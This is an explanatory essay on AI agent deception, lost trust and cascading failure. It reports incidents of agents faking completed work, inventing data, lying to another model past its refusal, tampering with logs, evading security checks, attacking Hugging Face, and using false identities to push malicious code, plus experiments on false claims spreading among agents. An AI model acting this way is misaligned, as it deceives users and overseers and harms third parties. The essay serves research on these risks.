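# Deceptive AI agents, lost trust and cascading failure

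## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, with tools or accounts, on someone's behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and that agents from different organisations are beginning to interact. People and other agents act on what an agent reports. If agents deceive, people may stop trusting the systems they depend on, and the loss of trust may spread through linked services and institutions until some of them fail. Researchers have observed parts of this sequence and modelled others, but no known event has included all of it.

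### An invented case

In an imaginary hospital, an AI agent orders supplies. Before each order goes out, a person has to count the stock and the agent has to report that the count took place. The agent's training rewarded completing orders on time. One evening nobody has counted the saline, but the agent still reports "stock checked". Without that report, the order would wait until morning. The supplier's agent reads the report and releases the hospital's emergency reserve to another customer. The hospital's scheduling agent books a full week of operations. A ward manager sees the report and doesn't send anyone to the storeroom.

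Suppose the lie stays hidden. The agent does the same thing over the following weeks, and the gap between the recorded stock and the real stock widens. Then a theatre nurse opens a cupboard and finds no saline, the reserve has gone elsewhere, and operations stop. Staff may well blame a late delivery and carry on using the agent. Nobody's trust had fallen before the shortage, and if staff had trusted the agent less, somebody might have checked the shelf.

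Now suppose a nurse spots the false report on the first evening, with several days of saline left. The hospital switches the agent off and counts by hand. The supplier cannot tell which earlier reports were false, so it demands a person's signature on every order. Other hospitals hear the news and switch off their own purchasing agents, including truthful ones from other vendors. Counting takes staff away from the wards, orders are delayed, and some hospitals run short. These shortages come from the withdrawal of trust, since the nurse caught the false report before it caused any harm.

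In both versions, the problem spreads from one organisation to another. The hospital can switch off its own agent, but it cannot make the supplier's agent discard what it has already read. Reid and colleagues argue that the central difficulty of such arrangements is that failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls apply.

### The five steps

Set out in order, the claim is this:

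1. Agents in use sometimes deceive.
2. Their false reports spread to people and other agents, who act on them.
3. People discover the deception, or come to suspect it, and their trust falls.
4. Lower trust makes people withdraw: they stop using the system, sharing with it or taking part in it.
5. Withdrawal, or continued reliance on hidden falsehoods, disables dependent services faster than anyone can repair them.

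Exposed deception, which the people affected discover or suspect, passes through all five steps. Hidden deception skips steps 3 and 4, going straight from the spread of false reports to the failure of services that rely on them, so evidence about trust bears only on the exposed route. If people quickly forgive deceptive machines, for instance, mass withdrawal would be less likely, but people would also soon go back to relying on reports that may be false. The two routes can also join when a shortage reveals months of hidden false reports at once, giving people far more to distrust than a single incident would.

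Suspicion alone can start the exposed route. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups in which people and machines interact, notes that merely suspecting that machines are present can change how people behave. The review treats people and machines as a single social system. The term "human-machine ecosystem" carries the same idea and means people, AI agents and institutions that act on one another's reports and decisions.

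Steps 1 and 5 set strict conditions. Step 1 concerns agents in use, and a laboratory demonstration that a system can deceive is a weaker finding. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, separate real harm from demonstrations for a similar reason. Step 5 requires failure to happen before repair. A hospital that has three days of saline and needs one day to recount its stock does not run out, even if its staff are angry with the agent. The failure can still be slow. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call a risk systemic when its consequences can affect a large part of society, and they include both sudden collapse, such as a blackout in an AI-run power grid, and slow erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media.

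### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "deceptive AI ecosystems" comes from Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi's (2023) short conference paper about ChatGPT, *Deceptive AI Ecosystems*. They proposed studying the chatbot together with the society around it, and described a loop in which users overestimate the system, check its answers less, and pass its errors on to other users as fact. At the extreme, they feared "a lack of shared trust among community members". They support the loop with examples of chatbot errors and earlier research on why people believe human-like chatbots, but neither shows that a community has lost trust in this way.

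In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) shifted the question from one chatbot to populations of agents. Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, names seven risk factors. It places deception under information asymmetries, where one party knows something that another does not, and the spread of errors under network effects. The difficulty of establishing trust is a separate risk factor. The report also describes how such factors can combine. Private information can start a conflict, the parties' reactions to one another can escalate it, and a lack of trust can prevent a settlement. This sequence has a similar form to the five steps, but it ends in an unresolved conflict rather than the failure of services. When the foundation announced the report in February 2025 (*New Report*), it wrote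 that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, included the last step, "cascading failures", in the top ten for agents it issued in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by a co-lead of that list, gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative and shut systems down, causing an outage even though there was no attacker. Another entry on the list covers people who trust an agent too much. In the example for that entry, an assistant declares a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements, and a finance operator approves the payment, which is fraudulent.

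Neither example involves a loss of trust. Both belong to the hidden route, and the mistaken alert need not involve deception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites both the OWASP category and the Cooperative AI Foundation's report as grounds for research on failures that compound across agents. The exposed route, in which the reaction to a lie does more damage than the lie, has received less attention in this literature.

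### Deception and error

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An AI system meets this definition if it regularly behaves in ways that produce false beliefs in others, and if that behaviour makes sense as a means to something else, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The system need not have beliefs, goals or consciousness. The paper's clearest example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing France, CICERO first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there, so a change of mind cannot explain the false promise.

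The imaginary purchasing agent fits the definition if its false reports occur when they would speed up orders. A scanner that misreads a label also produces a false stock figure, but this ordinary error doesn't fit the definition because the figure serves no purpose. Language models also invent facts, which researchers call hallucination or confabulation. When Zhan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists, it supplied titles that did not exist. Park and colleagues exclude confabulations because a confabulation on its own is not part of a systematic manipulation of others.

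A single false report rarely shows which of these has happened, but many reports together can. If the purchasing agent is miscounting, some of its figures should be too high and others too low, and the errors should continue when the hospital stops rewarding speed. If the false reports occur mostly where they earn the agent a reward, and stop when the reward is removed, deception is the better explanation. A faulty scanner might also err in only one direction, so one-sided errors are weak evidence of deception until someone changes the reward and checks whether the errors change too.

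Writers disagree about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues include cases where a model trained to imitate human text repeats a popular misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Zhan and colleagues go further and call hallucinations deceptive, though they accept that ChatGPT does not mislead anyone intentionally. If the term is used this broadly, step 1 is true almost by definition and gives little support to the steps that follow.

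The distinction between error and deception also matters for repair. Either can produce a false report that does the same damage downstream, but a deceptive system, unlike an error, may adapt to inspection. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulated trading program that practised spoofing, which misleads other traders about the state of the market. The program could adapt to evade detectors that researchers kept refining. But the more it disguised its spoofing, the less effective the spoofing became, so checks can limit deception even when they fail to catch it.

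### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's expectation that a system or institution will do what others rely on it to do. Reliance is acting on a system's output, with or without trust. A night pharmacist with no other source of stock figures relies on the purchasing agent even if she does not trust it. Her colleague may trust the agent and still count the shelf out of habit. Step 4 therefore does not follow automatically from step 3, because people who have lost trust withdraw only if they have an alternative or can do without the service.

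The supplier's software agent relies on the hospital's report in the sense that it takes the report as input and acts on it, but it need not have any expectation that could be disappointed. It keeps accepting such reports until a person, or a rule that a person wrote, makes it stop. A drop in human trust may therefore take a while to affect these agents, and may then affect many of them at once.

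A system's trustworthiness is how much it deserves to be trusted, and people can trust it more or less than that. Zhan and colleagues cite research in which users gave more credit to information from chatbots that seemed more human, but that kind of fluency is not evidence of accuracy. Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's actual reliability. When people trust a system too much, losing some of that trust improves their calibration.

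For example, suppose a recount costs the hospital £30, and each false stock report leads to a shortage costing £1,000 unless a recount catches it. If 90% of the agent's reports are true, skipping the recount costs £100 on average. Staff who believe that 99% are true expect it to cost £10, so they skip it. Once they discover the deception and lower their trust to 90%, they recount, and the average cost per order falls from £100 to £30.

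The same discovery does harm when distrust spreads to systems that do not deserve it. Suppose the hospital has a second agent whose reports really are right 99 times in 100. If staff now recount its orders as well, they pay £30 each time to avoid an average loss of £10. The hospital therefore loses an average of £20 on each of the honest agent's orders, while still gaining an average of £70 on each of the deceptive agent's. Distrusting both agents costs more than it saves once the honest agent places more than 3.5 times as many orders as the deceptive one.

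Economists have long known a version of this problem. Hammond and colleagues cite George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, in which a buyer who cannot trust a seller's word won't buy even a car in good condition. Honest sellers lose business because buyers cannot tell them from dishonest ones. The exposed route therefore depends heavily on whether people can tell which agents deceived them.

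### Cascades and common-mode failures

In a cascading failure, one part fails and causes failures in parts that depend on it, which then cause more. For example, a hospital might run out of saline and borrow from a neighbour, which then runs short and borrows from a third. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail at once from a shared cause, without one failure causing another. For example, if forty hospitals use purchasing agents built on the same model, a fault in the model could make the agents report stock they haven't checked, leaving all forty hospitals short on the same night.

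A cascade and a common-mode failure can look alike from outside, since in both cases many hospitals run short within days. The difference is that if the first hospital had kept its stock, the others would have been fine in the cascade but would still have run short in the common-mode failure. Hammond and colleagues give a reason to expect common-mode failures among agents: few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents are likely to share a small number of them, along with their faults. One event can also be both, if forty simultaneous shortages empty the supplier's warehouse and hospitals that never used the faulty model then run short too.

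Withdrawal of agents can also be either a response to a shared cause or a cascade. It is a response to a shared cause if forty hospitals read the same news story and switch off their agents the same morning. It is a cascade if each hospital switches off its agents because it saw its neighbour do so.

The remedies therefore differ. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and divisions between groups of agents, so that one agent's fault reaches fewer others. These measures don't help when forty hospitals share a faulty model. Hammond and colleagues suggest addressing that problem by varying the underlying models and introducing updates gradually.

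## Deception by AI agents in actual use

Laboratory experiments are an uncertain guide to step 1 of the claim, which concerns agents that people actually use. Some experiments push a model towards bad behaviour, and a model may act differently when it detects a test. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead draws on cases that ordinary users came across. The researchers, from the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which people shared a record of what an AI system had written or done. They identified 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

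They looked for "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as open disobedience, or concealment without disobedience. Deception overlaps with this category but is narrower.

### Counting incidents from public posts

The researchers first collected posts that mentioned an AI system, contained a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, so that a case that went viral counted only once.

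| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collection from X | 3,391,950 posts |
| First filter | 183,420 posts |
| Score of 5 or more out of 9 | 895 posts |
| Merging of duplicates | 698 incidents |

To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence, in a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and scheming had to be more plausible than innocent explanations. A post could still score 5 if the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or its credibility was in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic case. The 183,420 posts, which they describe as transcripts, are only those that the screening model selected for closer review. About one in 205 of them met the threshold.

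Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The researchers made these comparisons because growing public interest could produce more reports even if agents behaved no differently. If interest alone explained the rise, well-evidenced cases should have grown about as fast as weak ones.

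### What the count leaves open

These comparisons don't account for growth in the use of agents. Several new models for agent work came out during those five months, as did OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. If five times as many agents had been in use in March as in October, incidents would have risen about fivefold even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use could explain the increase, as could more capable models, a stronger tendency to scheme or a change in what users report. The kind of evidence may also have changed. An agent working on someone's files usually leaves a step-by-step record, which makes a more convincing post than a complaint about a chatbot.

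The study also cannot give a rate of deception, because it has no count of the interactions in which an agent could have deceived someone and didn't. Users tend to post dramatic cases. People who work in technology are over-represented on X, and many professionals cannot share transcripts from work. The researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. People can only post about a deception they have noticed, so the figures leave out any false report that everyone still believes, which matters for the hidden route.

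Some of the posts may be fakes, because anyone can doctor a screenshot. The researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, advertisements and implausible evidence, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. To check the model's judgement, two experts scored 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between the model and the experts' consensus was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. A rare mistake might not show up in 52 selected posts, but it could produce many false alarms in a search through 183,420. If the model had wrongly passed one unsuitable post in every 500, about 365 of the 895 would be false alarms.

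Even a perfectly accurate count of scheming-related incidents would include some that were not deceptions. In one case, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The agent was disobedient, but the user could see what it was doing. The highest-scoring incident, and the only one to score 8, also happened mostly in the open. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent tried to manipulate him by publishing a blog post that accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this.

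Several of the more serious harms in the collection may not have involved deception by an agent. Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon's cloud business used internally, deleted and rebuilt a computing environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that misunderstood instructions could explain such cases. In another case, a stranger manipulated an agent, which sent them about $270,000 worth of cryptocurrency tokens, far more than they had asked for.

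The better evidence for step 1 comes from individual cases in which an agent gave its user a false account of its own work. There are many such cases, and most often the agent claimed to have done something it had not done. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user for months that suggested edits to an online encyclopedia were in a review queue, and supplied ticket numbers and waiting times, but the queue did not exist. Another user asked an agent built on the Kimi model to start a different model, Claude Opus. The agent failed to start it and then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. These false reports have the same form as "stock checked" in the imaginary hospital.

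### Three hard cases

A user wanted a coding agent called CofounderGPT to fix a bug in a dashboard. The agent repeatedly said it had fixed the bug when it had not. It then invented data that made the fix appear to work, and explained that it did this "so you'd stop being angry".

The early claims could be errors. An agent that changes code without testing it may report success in good faith, as a careless programmer might. The invented data is harder to explain as an error, because it made the dashboard look right without making it work. Programmers often use dummy data for testing, but they label it, and this agent presented the figures as results. It wasn't following instructions either, since the user had asked for a repair. The agent's confession is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible motive on request whether or not that motive influenced it. But the false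 reports had a clear use, which was to end the complaints. If the post is genuine, deception is the best explanation. Researchers could test this by asking the agent to repair many faults, some of them impossible to fix, and checking whether it invents data mainly for the impossible ones.

In another case, one model lied to a second on a user's behalf. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, was trying to transcribe a YouTube video, and Google's Gemini refused to help on safety grounds. Without reporting the refusal to the user, Claude Code gave Gemini a false account of what the transcript was for, and Gemini complied.

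From the user's side this looks like obedience, since the agent did its assigned job and the user lost nothing. But the agent also told Gemini something false in order to change what Gemini did, so it deceived Gemini. If the user had asked for the false explanation, the user would share responsibility, but Gemini would still have acted on a falsehood. The definition requires a regular pattern, and a single exchange cannot show that Claude Code does this regularly. Such cases are also hard to count, because the deceived program cannot complain and the user who benefits has little reason to.

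In the last case, Gemini mentioned in an answer that the user had worked with Alembic, a database tool, and the user asked how it knew. Gemini replied that it had made a logical inference. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, it had drawn on stored personal information. Its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, contained a plan to hide this.

Without the chain of thought, this would look like an ordinary error, because language models often explain their own answers wrongly. The written plan is evidence of deception but not proof. Chains of thought do not always reflect what produced an answer, and the paper advises extra caution where an incident depends on one. The model may also have misled the user to comply with a developer's instruction not to discuss stored data. The user would still have been deceived, but the developer's policy would be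 the cause. Google could test this by removing any such instruction and checking whether the model still gives the cover story.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

Outsiders usually see only a few lines of an agent's work. Two investigations in the summer of 2026 drew on much fuller records, but both concerned tests rather than ordinary use.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that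 hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into the software. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the data. So they tried to make their cheating look like legitimate work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

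METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, which hid what the agent had run or what the computer had returned. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The agents had also misjudged the scorer, because OpenAI explained that its version did not check how they had obtained the answer. The tampering therefore did not improve their scores.

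The agents' main target was therefore a machine. They also reasoned frequently about how to avoid automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They seldom wrote about hiding anything from people, and the strongest examples METR found were fairly modest. In one, an agent submitted malicious code, labeled as temporary diagnostics, to Hugging Face. In another exchange, one agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan.

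A false record meant for a machine can also mislead people, since engineers and investigators may rely on the same transcripts. The agents also did not report one another. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. Silence meets the definition of deception only if it is part of a way of creating false beliefs. But the agents' silence left OpenAI relying on them being separated from one another when they no longer were.

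OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. One of its teams noticed such messages in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand the messages' significance. On 20 July, ten weeks after the first message, the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were leaving their messages in a shared software store where few people thought to look, and lies explain little of the delay.

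The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is provisional. METR's team had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading, though the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of the malicious code labelled as diagnostics did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them elsewhere. The study of posts on X has a similar weakness, because a Claude model scored all the evidence, including posts about Claude.

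### False identities in a British test

Later that month, agents in a British government test did try to deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

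In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agent also claimed it had included the malicious content by accident, and timed further fake endorsements to look independent.

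On GitHub, the site where developers share and review code, the agent hid from the maintainer and other users what the code did and that all its supporters were the agent itself. This is unlikely to have been an error, because the agent invented several people who made the same case. The central deception failed because the maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

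Obedience partly explains the agent's behaviour. The testers had asked it to solve a hacking challenge and had not told it to leave real people alone, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think the faulty instructions fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

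It is uncertain how far the agent recognised that the maintainer was a real person, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. If the agent took the maintainer to be part of the simulation, its false identities were closer to CICERO's false promise in *Diplomacy*, a move within a game. Although the maintainer received the same false messages either way, the distinction would matter to anyone predicting how the same model would behave in an office.

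Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were also not independent, so these percentages are less reliable as rates than they look. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so the 21% may largely reflect what that agent started.

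### From tests to ordinary use

Both tests had agents attack software, a job that involves trickery, and the testers had switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. OpenAI had not, but most of the agents in its incident ran on a research model that the company did not intend to release. AISI reported no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The nearest case in ordinary use is the matplotlib agent, which also pressured a maintainer, but through a public blog post rather than a group of invented supporters.

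Many of the agents in the tests had a task they could not complete, or thought they could not, and expected someone or something to check the result. This also happens in everyday work. CofounderGPT was in a similar position, since it had failed to repair a fault and its user kept looking at the dashboard. Training may make false reports more likely in such situations, because an agent rewarded whenever its work appears successful can learn to make failed work look successful. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then reinforced it.

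The evidence therefore supports a modest version of step 1. Some agents in ordinary use give their users false reports of finished work, and at least some of these reports are better explained by deception than by error. A sustained campaign to deceive strangers with false identities has so far been found only in a test. How often agents deceive is unknown, but it affects what people should do. Given the costs in the hospital example, recounting every order is worthwhile only if more than 3% of the reports are false. A hospital cannot determine from the 698 incidents whether its own agent exceeds that rate.

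Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use their internal monitoring data to measure how common particular behaviours are. A developer could, for example, compare 1,000 randomly chosen reports of finished work with logs of what the agent actually did, which would be enough to distinguish a 1% rate of false reports from a 5% rate. It would then have to determine which false reports were deceptive and which were mistakes. It would also need to prevent the agent from altering the logs, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had learned to falsify the record of their own commands.

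## How a false report spreads from one agent to others

A false report that nobody else reads harms only the agent's own user. For step 2 of the claim to hold, other agents must accept the report as true, act on it and pass it on. In several 2026 experiments, small groups of language-model agents did this readily. Other groups corrected errors, mostly when their members could check a claim against information they already had.

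### How one statement comes to look like several

Suppose the scheduling agent in the imaginary hospital relies on the false "stock checked" report and writes in the weekly plan that there is enough saline. It saves the plan in shared memory, a set of files that several agents can read and add to. The next morning, the purchasing agent reads the plan and writes a second report that cites it. The supplier's agent now has three documents that agree, although nobody has counted the saline.

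Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that stored errors can "later reappear as apparent corroboration". Their paper proposes a design for safer agents and does not measure how often this happens. Suppose, for example, that 10% of reports about the stock on a shelf are false. If three agents count the shelf separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, but if two of them copy the first agent's report, the chance is still 10%. An agent that mistakes the copies for separate counts therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of 100.

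The repetition can also be deliberate. Li and colleagues describe an online auction where a seller's agents bid and comment to make an item look scarce. The agent in the British test similarly invented supporters for its own code.

### When a falsehood grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled the spread of a single false claim through a group of agents that work in rounds. Their model has three quantities:

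- **β, the transmission rate**, is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in one round after reading it in one colleague's output.
- **δ, the correction rate**, is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it by the next round, because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks an outside source.
- **ρ(A), the spectral radius**, measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. A is a grid with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If every agent reads the same number of colleagues, ρ(A) is simply that number.

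Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the false claim in a given round. In the next round, the probability is

(1 − δ)·sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)·[1 − ∏(1 − β·sⱼ)]

where the product ∏ runs over every colleague j whose output agent i reads. The part before the plus sign is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The rest is the chance that it did not hold the claim but picked it up from at least one colleague.

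While the claim is rare, every s is close to zero, so (1 − sᵢ) is nearly 1 and the square bracket is nearly β times the sum of the colleagues' probabilities. If each agent reads ρ colleagues and all have the same small probability s, the next value is about (1 − δ)·s + β·ρ·s. Each round therefore multiplies s by about 1 − δ + β·ρ, and the claim grows only if β·ρ is greater than δ, which makes this factor greater than 1. For uneven networks, the same condition holds with ρ(A) in place of ρ, because the fastest-growing pattern of belief across the agents grows by a factor of 1 − δ + β·ρ(A) each round.

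When β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, a false claim spreads among four agents that all read one another. Each reads three colleagues, so ρ = 3 and β·ρ = 0.6, which is greater than δ, and the claim grows by 10% a round. Removing two of the six links between the agents can turn the group into a ring, in which each agent reads only its two neighbours. Then ρ = 2 and β·ρ = 0.4, so the claim shrinks by 10% a round and dies out.

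The approximation leaves out two effects that matter once the claim is no longer rare. Agents that already hold it cannot adopt it again, and several colleagues may reach the same agent at once. Under the complete equation, each agent's probability of holding the claim levels off at about 14% in the fully linked group.

The equation also tracks averages, and chance matters a great deal with only four agents. If one agent starts with the claim, there is a 50% chance that it drops the claim in the first round and a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of its three colleagues picks it up. The claim therefore vanishes after one round in about 26% of cases, even in the network where the equation predicts it will spread. In the ring the figure is 32%, so the two networks differ less at the start than the threshold suggests.

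In the model, each repetition of the claim is also another independent chance to persuade an agent. An agent that reads the claim from one colleague has a 20% chance of adopting it. Reading it from three colleagues raises the chance to 49%, even if all three copied the same report.

### How the condition compares with experiments

Xie and colleagues estimated these rates from experiments with five agents in four network shapes. Their estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, far below the 0.5 in the example, and their estimates of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. When all five agents read one another, β·ρ was 1.48 and δ was 0.025. At such values, almost any network with feedback exceeds the threshold, so the condition is little help in telling safe designs from unsafe ones.

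These estimates need some caution because the experiment tracked a random codeword, not a false statement. An agent has no reason to correct a codeword, so a low correction rate δ may only mean that language models repeat text they have read. But when the researchers fitted the model to records of attacks that used false claims, δ was still no higher than 0.02 in one analysis and 0.10 in another, so the use of a codeword does not fully explain the low rate.

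The condition also fails to predict the outcome in a chain, where each agent reads only what earlier agents wrote. No route leads back, so ρ(A) is 0 and the claim should never grow, whatever the value of β. Yet when Xie and colleagues planted a falsehood at the start of two four-agent chains, it reached 89% of the agents in one and all of them in the other. The spectral radius describes whether a claim can persist by circulating. In a chain, a claim can reach every agent in a single pass, and with δ near zero, no agent drops it. The researchers call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

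The researchers planted a false notice, plausible but outdated, that a data source had moved. They tested it in six frameworks, which are software packages for running agents together. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in groups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. But the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, so that agent may have passed it on more because it was following instructions than because it was fooled.

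Another test put false claims into ordinary messages. On their own, the claims corrupted the finished work in fewer than 12% of tasks in all but one setting. When the message added a phrase such as "per company policy", the figure rose to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. Language-model agents can therefore reject a falsehood, but β depends heavily on how official the falsehood looks, and a stock report from a hospital's own purchasing system looks very official.

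How far a falsehood spreads also depends on which agent it starts with. In LangGraph, a framework in which a supervising agent hands out work, a falsehood that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached about 10% of them.

### One deceiver among five agents

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested a group of five agents that needed to share information to find the truth. The researchers wrote 120 stories in which characters move an object, and gave the agents different parts of each story. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle and back to the pantry. No agent sees every move, but together they have enough information to work out where the turnip ends up.

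Two agents, Hannah and Lucas, see the turnip's last move. In the honest version, both report it. In the deceptive version, Hannah claims that the turnip later went back to the green bottle. The agents exchange testimony and hold three rounds of public discussion, voting privately at each stage. The researchers ran every story both ways with three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, which gave 360 honest runs and 360 deceptive ones.

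A run counted as a success when at least three of the four agents other than Hannah chose the true location. Honest groups succeeded in 72.5% of runs, and groups with a deceiver in 14.2%. About half of the failures with a deceiver ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended without agreement. Grok-4.5 did best in the honest runs and worst in the deceptive ones, so skill at combining honest evidence did not protect a group against a lie.

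The honest agents failed even though they had heard the truth. The three agents who had not seen the last move mentioned the two witnesses at similar rates, but by the end 70.7% of their statements endorsed the deceiver's account and 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's. The honest agents were mostly passing on what other honest agents had repeated to them. Among agents that held only one of the two accounts in the last round, the true account was on average 1.3 steps from the original witness and the false one 2.7.

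The experiment makes the lie hard to reject. In 40 of the stories, the deceiver invents an extra move at the end, as Hannah does. A listener who assumes that everyone is honest may conclude that Lucas missed the move. Yan and colleagues found this kind of lie the most disruptive. The other stories use subtler lies, such as presenting an old report as a recent one. The results therefore partly reflect misplaced trust in a witness, and are weaker evidence of how well agents reason when they have cause for suspicion.

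### Falsehoods that outlast their source

Yan and colleagues tested whether the deceiver had to keep arguing by repeating the 120 stories with GPT-5.5 and removing the key witness before the discussion. When the witness left without testifying, the other four agents still found the truth in 93 stories (77.5%). When the witness gave one false statement before leaving, the success rate fell by 46.7 percentage points, close to the result when the deceiver stayed. In the last round, 273 honest agents across the stories still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of them endorsed it.

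Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied a setting closer to the hospital's shared files. Six agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. One, the fabricator, promoted an invented claim and published articles supporting it. Any honest agent that accepted the claim also published an article, which the others could then find and use as evidence. The researchers tested 540 such claims on ten models.

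When asked about the claims directly, the models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in the network, honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and network. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35%, GPT-5.5 50% and Qwen3-32B, an older open model, about 95%. The claims were about things that do not exist, so the only web pages that mentioned them came from the fabricator or from agents that had accepted the claim. Accepting a plausible claim on that basis is understandable, but four Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims the researchers had rated impossible.

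The pattern of links between agents hardly affected how many accepted the claims in the end. For Qwen3-8B, acceptance was between 84% and 86% whether all six agents exchanged messages or only those next to one another in a tree. Calculated from messages alone, ρ(A) would be 5 for the fully linked group and about 1.9 for the tree. The results were probably similar because every agent could search the same web. A hospital that maps the messages between its agents, but not the files they all read, would underestimate how easily a falsehood can spread.

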